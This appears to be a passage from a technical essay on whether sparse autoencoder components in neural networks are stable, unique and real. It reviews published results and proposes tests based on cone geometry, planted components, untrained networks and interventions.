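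It is also unclear how much a shared mean direction contributed to the original results. Fel and colleagues report standardizing their data, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. The published measurements imply that a single direction accounts for about 17% of the total squared length of the archetypal dictionary, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE. This difference could come from a shared mean direction or, as Fel and colleagues interpret it, from useful structure in the dictionary, and the measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations.

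Even with these limits, the ablation is strong evidence against the original explanation. The first comparison changed both the constraint and the starting point, but changing the starting point alone was enough to produce the agreement.

The same problem may affect other studies. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of entries that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. In two of the paper's three examples of matched entries, which come from another SAE, the entry has the same position in both dictionaries. With at least 16,000 positions, this would be very unlikely unless the runs shared a starting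 point. If they did, runs with different seeds might agree even less.

Three people who wrote the archetypal paper, including Fel and Lubana, have since contributed to a different account of instability. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary of this 2026 work, a concept that occupies several dimensions can have several valid SAE descriptions, so we should expect different seeds to give different entries. The work isn't a reply to the ablation, which came out later.

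### Averages and corners

The archetypal constraint and separability lead to the same answer in an ideal case where every sample is a reference point, $\delta$ is zero, the non-negative weights reproduce the data exactly, and there are as many entries as corner lines in the data's cone. The cone of the entries then equals the cone of the samples, as in the proof for anchor samples, so the entries must be the corners.

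This argument fails for cluster centres because averaging moves points inwards. Suppose two components have profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the samples are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 1).

| | Available points | Can it return the true profiles? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for anchor samples | the four samples | yes, (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Strict archetypal SAE with two clusters | averages of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | no |

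The strict archetypal SAE can't reconstruct the pure samples exactly either. A relaxed version could reach the true profiles if $\delta$ were at least 0.14, but with a slightly larger $\delta$, profiles wider than the true ones would fit too.

The constraint also allows entries in the middle of the data. In the DINOv2 comparison, the relaxed archetypal entries had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with their nearest samples, which shows that they resemble real activations. But most activations are probably mixtures, so an entry can be close to a sample without being close to a corner.

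In one test, Fel and colleagues tried to keep the corners by reducing the activations to ten principal components and using the corners of the convex hull in that space as reference points. Cluster centres worked better. But ten dimensions are too few to preserve the corners for thousands of components, so the test is weak evidence about whether anchor samples exist.

In the images with four objects, a ruby never appears alone, so the ruby component has no anchor sample. If an image's activation is roughly the average of its four objects' activations, the average of all the images with rubies is still only a quarter ruby. An entry at this average could detect rubies well, because the other images contain none. But the true profile lies outside the hull, so a strict archetypal SAE can't learn it. An SAE can therefore have 95% accuracy and still learn the wrong profiles.

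*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes that DINO's activations for natural images are sums of several mixtures, such as one of animals, one of colours and one of textures. If every rabbit also has a colour and a texture, no activation would consist of "rabbit" alone, and the profile of "rabbit" may again lie outside the hull.

The ablation therefore counts against the archetypal constraint as an explanation for reproducible SAEs, but it doesn't test separability. Neither study searched for samples that contain only one component. Changing the seed wouldn't test separability either. Successive projection uses no random numbers, so it returns the same profiles every time it runs on the same data, even if all the samples it selects are mixtures.

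## How can a claim of unique components be tested?

An analyst who reports having found "the" components of a data set could be making any of three claims.

- **Stable:** repeated runs return the same components.
- **Unique:** no other factorization fits the data under the stated assumptions.
- **Real:** the components correspond to something the network uses or, in air studies, to actual sources.

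A method can give the same result every time even when that result is not unique. On the original steel-mill data, successive projection always returns the profiles (6, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 3), but the true profiles fit the data equally well.

A factorization can also be unique even if the network doesn't use its components. Suppose one neuron responds only to cats and another only to dogs, and some texts mention only cats while others mention only dogs. Each component then has an anchor sample and an anchor neuron, so the factorization is unique. But if both neurons have outgoing weights of zero, they have no effect on the rest of the network. Shi and colleagues describe a less contrived case. In suitable random one-layer networks, a linear map can detect whether any two inputs are both active, although the network hasn't been trained to use this information.

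Researchers don't always distinguish these claims. For example, Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable when its training runs agree, which is stability in the terms above. They chose this definition because researchers can measure agreement between runs without knowing the network's true components, which are unknown for real networks.

### A sequence of tests

The sequence below tests whether the anchor-sample geometry fits an activation matrix. The sequence as a whole is a proposal. No published study appears to have applied the individual steps labeled as proposals to activations.

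| Step | What a bad result means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the half-space condition | linearly independent profiles with non-negative weights can't fit exactly | known theorem; proposal for activations |
| 2. Compare $K$ with the effective rank | if $K$ is larger, the weights are generally ambiguous | established |
| 3. Find corners on half the texts and test the other half against their cone | the corners are just the extremes of one sample | proposal |
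| 4. Count nearly pure samples in the other half | the corner may be an outlier | used in air studies; proposal for activations |
| 5. Refit from new starts and on resampled texts | the components aren't stable | established |
| 6. Plant known components | the method misses components of that kind | established on artificial data; proposal for real activations |
| 7. Repeat on random data and an untrained network | if the result is the same, it isn't evidence of anything learned | established for SAEs; proposal for corner searches |

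### Does the cone have K corners?

**Step 1** has to use uncentred data, because centred data always fail the check. Gillis and Kumar prove that the check gives the same answer on the coordinates from any exact factorization with as many components as the data's rank as it does on the full data. If the data have rank 100, the linear program therefore needs only 100 unknowns, even for a layer with thousands of neurons.

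A single faulty sample can make the exact check fail, so it is more informative to count exceptions. After scaling every sample to length 1, an analyst can solve

$$\min_{z,\,\xi} \ \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{such that} \quad z \cdot y_i \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

on half the texts, and then count how many samples in the other half have a zero or negative inner product with $z$. A few exceptions per million could be noise, while 5% would be a serious problem for the model. Using separate texts also guards against a pass that comes only from having too few samples. A genuine pass shows that the cone has a tip, but not how many corners it has.

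**Step 2** is to estimate how many directions carry more than noise. A common method is to shuffle the values within each channel, which destroys the relationships between channels, and then count how many singular values of the real matrix exceed their counterparts in the shuffled one. If $K$ is larger than this count, the difficulties of having more components than dimensions apply. If $K$ is much smaller, the omitted components act as noise and can create false corners.

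**Step 3** needs a way to separate bad corners from ordinary noise. For a sample $y$ from the second half, let $Py$ be the closest point in the space spanned by the $K$ profiles, and $\hat y$ the closest point in their cone. Then

$$\|y - \hat y\|^2 = \|y - Py\|^2 + \|Py - \hat y\|^2$$

The first term measures what the $K$ components can't explain with weights of any sign. The second measures how far the sample lies outside the cone, so only this term tests the corners. For example, with the profiles (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the sample (3, −1, 1) has $Py = (3, -1, 0)$ and $\hat y = (3, 0, 0)$, and each term equals 1.

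If the corners are right and the noise is equally large in every direction, the second term should average at most $K/(d-K)$ times the first. With 100 components in 768 dimensions, this limit is about 15%. A much larger ratio means that the second half of the data extends well beyond the corners from the first half.

A good result still doesn't show that the corners are pure, because the second half would fit inside the cone perfectly even if the purest samples in both halves were only 80% pure.

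**Step 4** uses the vector $z$ from step 1 to measure purity. If $z$ has a positive inner product with every profile, the share of component $k$ in sample $i$ is

$$\frac{W_{ik}\,(z \cdot h_k)}{\sum_l W_{il}\,(z \cdot h_l)}$$

If no sample in the second half has a share near 1, the corner may be a single odd token. If many do, the analyst should check that they come from different tokens and contexts. The tokens with enormous activations, for example, could supply thousands of "pure" samples of a component that carries little information about the text. Checking for samples with shares near 1 is also partly circular, as it was in the Greenland study.

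### Do other runs agree?

Each run in step 5 needs its own starting point, as the Archetypal SAE dispute showed. Successive projection has no random start, so the analyst has to resample the data instead. Resampling whole texts is best because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

If two runs produce different components but fit equally well and both satisfy the assumptions, the components aren't unique. If one run fits worse, the algorithm may have stopped at a local optimum. Agreement between runs doesn't prove uniqueness, so analysts can also search deliberately for alternatives, as air-pollution analysts do with Fpeak.

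The comparison should cover weights as well as profiles. For standard SAEs on Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues found that matched profiles had an average cosine of 0.81. But of the entries active in either run for a given token, only about 40% were active in both, so two runs would often give different lists of components for the same token.

The encoder can cause much of this disagreement. On artificial data, Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs whose weights could be positive or negative. The profiles agreed well, with an average cosine of 0.94, but the overlap between active entries was only 49%. When a slower algorithm computed the weights from the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 91%.

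### Do planted components come back?

Planting components (**step 6**) is the only way to compare an answer with the truth. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated samples from 3,200 random profiles in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of entries and average number of active entries. The table shows the share of profiles that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to at least one entry.

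| Planted components | TopK SAE | Three other types |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 99.9% | almost none |
| Some much rarer than others | 43% | 7% to 9% |

In the first setting, BatchTopK, one of the other types, explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 profiles. The TopK result shows that the data contained enough information to find the profiles, so the failures came from the other methods. In the second setting, all four types explained about 71% of the variance but found mostly the common components.

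*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic artificial data, with 16,384 components in 768 dimensions. Some components tend to occur together, and others can be active only when a "parent" component is, just as something can be a dog only if it is an animal. No type of SAE recovered the components perfectly. One type, which selects entries one at a time, reconstructed the samples well by exploiting overlaps between profiles, without learning the true profiles. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a method that fails on data built to match its assumptions is unlikely to work on real models. Success on such data would be weaker evidence than failure, because real activations may not match those assumptions.

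Neither benchmark is a fair test of corner searches. In the version of Korznikov and colleagues' data where components are equally common, a given component appears alone in about one of every 80 billion samples, so the design of the data would make a search for anchors fail.

A better test would add a known profile to real activations. The analyst could add it to 2% of the samples at a typical strength, insert a few samples in which it supplies 100% of the total, and then repeat the test with 90% and 80% in those few samples. A corner search should recover the profile at 100%. Its error at 80% would show how wrong the other profiles could be if their purest samples were equally mixed. The added profile should overlap with the others about as much as they overlap with each other, because a profile at right angles to everything else would be unusually easy to find.

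Researchers can also use planted components to test the scores they give SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an ideal SAE with exactly the right profiles and weights for 4,096 of the components in *SynthSAEBench*. Shi and colleagues report that this ideal SAE ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on one common score. That score measures whether switching off selected entries removes a misleading cue from a classifier, so even a test based on interventions can rate the wrong components higher than the right ones.

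### Does an untrained network give the same result?

For the random data in **step 7**, an analyst can draw samples from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations. These samples have the same shared direction and effective rank as the activations, but no built-in corners. If they produce as many stable components or nearly pure samples as the activations do, those results are not evidence of corners in the activations.

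An untrained network is a harder comparison because it processes real text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each SAE entry and used the description to predict which tokens activated it. These predictions scored similarly for trained and random networks in many settings, especially with larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, which removed any consistent link between words and activations.

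The geometry suggests one reason. If a random layer multiplies every sample by a matrix $R$, then

$$YR = W(HR)$$

A linear layer changes the profiles but not the weights, so an anchor sample in the input is still an anchor sample in the output. Occurrences of the same word already form a cluster when they enter the network, because they all start from the same vector. A nonlinear layer may not preserve the weights exactly, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random nonlinear layers kept or strengthened the appearance of sparse components.

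Entries in random networks, however, tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while entries in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still find learned components in trained networks, but that the similar scores aren't evidence that they do.

The difference is easier to measure in chess, because researchers know the state of the board. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on a network that reads lists of chess moves. The best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1 for how well individual entries identify facts about the board, compared with 0.11 for an untrained network. The scores for reconstructing the board from the entries were 0.85 and 0.01.

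Another proposed test, for ordinary text, is to compare the components of the trained network with those of an untrained one. Each network has its own coordinates, so researchers couldn't compare the components' profiles. They could compare the weights, because both networks can process the same tokens. If a component's weights closely match those of a component in the untrained network, it probably reflects the text. Components without a close match are better candidates for something the network learned.

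### What can an intervention establish?

Air-pollution analysts can check components against wind, traffic and the locations of known emitters, as they did in Curtis Bay and Greenland. This evidence is mostly observational, whereas interpretability researchers routinely run experiments in which they change the amount of a component and rerun the network. If the output changes as expected, they know that moving the activation in that direction affects the output for the prompts they tested.

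This can reveal components that fit the data but have little effect on the network's output. Shi and colleagues describe a layer whose highest-variance direction had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained only to reconstruct the activations still used 593 dictionary entries to represent that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output used 2.

An intervention is much weaker evidence that a component is the right one. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation raises the score of the word "cat" and the second raises the score of "dog".

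| Change to the activation | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| add 5 units of (1, 0) | +5 | 0 |
| add 5 units of (0.8, 0.2) | +4 | +1 |

Both changes make the network more likely to write "cat", so both profiles pass a steering test. We might prefer the first because it has no side effect, but whether a change has a side effect depends on which outputs we measure. If we measured the total for both animals and the difference between them, the profiles (1, 1) and (1, −1) would have the fewest side effects.

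An intervention that replaces all the components in a subspace at once can't distinguish between the profiles $H$ and $Q^{-1}H$. Both sets span the same space, so an analyst can make the same changes with either.

This may help to explain a result from Korznikov and colleagues. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but kept each profile's cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. They then tried to edit facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. The edits could use many entries together, so the entries didn't need to be right individually. Each restricted profile could also still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a learned direction. When the profiles were fixed at random, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

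Limiting how many entries an edit can change makes the test more demanding. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which person a sentence refers to. When researchers could change only a few entries, SAEs with random, fixed profiles did much worse than trained ones.

Testing changes in pairs could distinguish between profiles more directly, although this is also a proposal. Suppose a later layer subtracts 1 from both the amount of "cat" and the amount of "dog", applies a ReLU to each, and adds the results. Starting from zero, we add two units of each profile, first separately and then together.

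| Profiles | First alone | Second alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |

The effects add up only for the first pair, which matches how the later layer processes the activation. This test works because the layer is nonlinear. If the rest of the network is linear over the range tested, the effects add up for every choice of profiles, so the test can't distinguish between those choices.
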